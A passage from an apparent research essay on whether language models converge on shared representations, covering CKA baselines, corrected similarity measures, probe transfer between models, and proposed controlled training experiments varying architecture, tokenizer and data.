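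Trained models score 0.83 to 0.90 elsewhere in the same study, so the comparison may depend on how the researchers averaged over layers. CKA is also inflated when there are few inputs. Two unrelated clouds of random points score about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 800 prompts and the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B, that is 0.79. The baseline is lower for real activations, which vary mostly along fewer directions, and training may lower it further.

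Random overlap would be below 1%, so chance can't explain the shared neighbours. A simpler explanation is that prompts with many words in common get similar vectors even in a random network.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for two distortions in similarity scores. Wider models score higher by chance, and so do deeper ones when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers, since two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. The correction shuffles the inputs of one model many times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and counts only similarity above what shuffling produces.

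Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely in which inputs they place near each other, but there is little sign that the models' overall geometry converges.

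Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, defend the hypothesis with a different measure. They rotate one model's space to fit another's, then measure how closely the direction from one input to another (from "cat" to "dog", say) matches in the two. Agreement across language models averaged 0.91 for concepts and 0.73 for individual texts, but was near zero in untrained models. On another of their measures, untrained models scored about as high as trained ones, so whether untrained models look alike depends heavily on the measure.

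*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, because they asked a different question, whether agreement grows with capability. Part of the drop may be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the distances cover a narrow range.

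The "drivers" in Wu and Khosla's title are properties of the input text, so the study can't show whether architecture or training data caused the agreement. Scrambling the words in one model's input sentences lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22. When both models received lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31, so a good part of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning.

### Why similar representations are weak evidence of a shared mechanism

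Wu and Khosla also gave one model "The president advised the doctor" and the other "The doctor advised the president". Such swaps barely changed the measured agreement between the models. Two models could therefore score highly without keeping track of roles in the same way, even though entity binding and indirect object identification depend on which entity has which role.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordering tags that Lee and colleagues found in single attention heads take up only two or three dimensions. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so two models could share such a tag and still have a low CKA score.

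A similarity score also doesn't show whether a model uses the information being measured. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common result. Removing the corresponding directions changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They also found that similarity was high in earlier layers (0.875) and low in later ones (0.274), and argue that findings about how models process input should transfer between families better than findings about late reasoning circuits. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires interventions.

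The untrained baseline is therefore a problem mainly for claims based on similarity scores. It does little to weaken evidence from interventions such as exchanging binding tags, because an untrained model gives no correct answers for the exchange to reverse.

### Shared data as part of what deployed models have in common

Many uses of interpretability don't require a mechanism to be inevitable. Monitoring the models people use, for example, requires knowing whether the mechanism occurs in those models. If nearly all of them are trained on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub, the next one probably will be too, and a mechanism that depends on this text may well recur in it.

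The worry about dependence has a good answer for someone who wants to generalise only to models like the present ones. Shared training text is a feature of those models, so the correlation it causes is not a source of error for that purpose. The effective-number formula instead treats the tested models as a sample from all the models that developers could have trained.

However, the reply holds only while model families share the same conditions. If developers change tokenizers, replace much of the web text with synthetic data or move to recurrent designs, mechanisms that depended on the old conditions could fail to appear in many new families at once. Nine successful replications under the old conditions would be weak evidence that the mechanisms would survive such changes.

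### Experiments that could separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect and then look for the mechanism in each. Comparing existing families rarely separates them. The Pythia and OLMoE models that Xu studied, for instance, differ in both training text and design.

Several groups have trained suitable sets of models for other purposes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared a transformer with two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, all trained on the same text in the same order. *TokSuite* (2025) varied only the tokenizer, and *TokEval* (2026) varied both the tokenizer and the mixture of training text. The token counts below for the first two papers are calculated from their training settings.

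| What varies | Models | Training per model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and seed | 18, with 130 to 169 million parameters | about 2 billion tokens |
| Second language | 40, with 310 million parameters | 50 to 100 million tokens |
| Tokenizer | one per tokenizer, plus two extra seeds | about 105 billion tokens on 8 GPUs |
| Tokenizer and text | 46 tokenizers, some with both text mixtures, with 1.27 billion parameters | no figure |

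An experiment that compares tokenizers can give its models the same amount of text or the same amount of training, but not both. In *TokSuite*, a model with the Comma tokenizer needed 161,938 training steps to process the same text that a model with Llama's tokenizer processed in 100,000.

Because the causes can interact, the most informative design would train a model for every combination of them. Three architectures, three bodies of text, three tokenizers and three seeds make 81 models. With a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens each, the models would together take about 90,000 GPU-hours, roughly 9% of the computation that Meta used for its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. A large laboratory could afford that, but most academic groups could not. At LLaMA's size, each of the 81 models would take about a million GPU-hours. Researchers would also have to look for the mechanism in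 every model, which is slow unless the test is largely automatic.

Changing the data only at the end of training takes less compute. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and 21% of some Pythia runs after making most pronouns in the data feminine, which reduced the models' gender bias. A researcher could remove repeated names from the last fifth of the training text and check whether the name mover heads weaken. This would show whether the data maintain the mechanism, but not whether they caused it to form.
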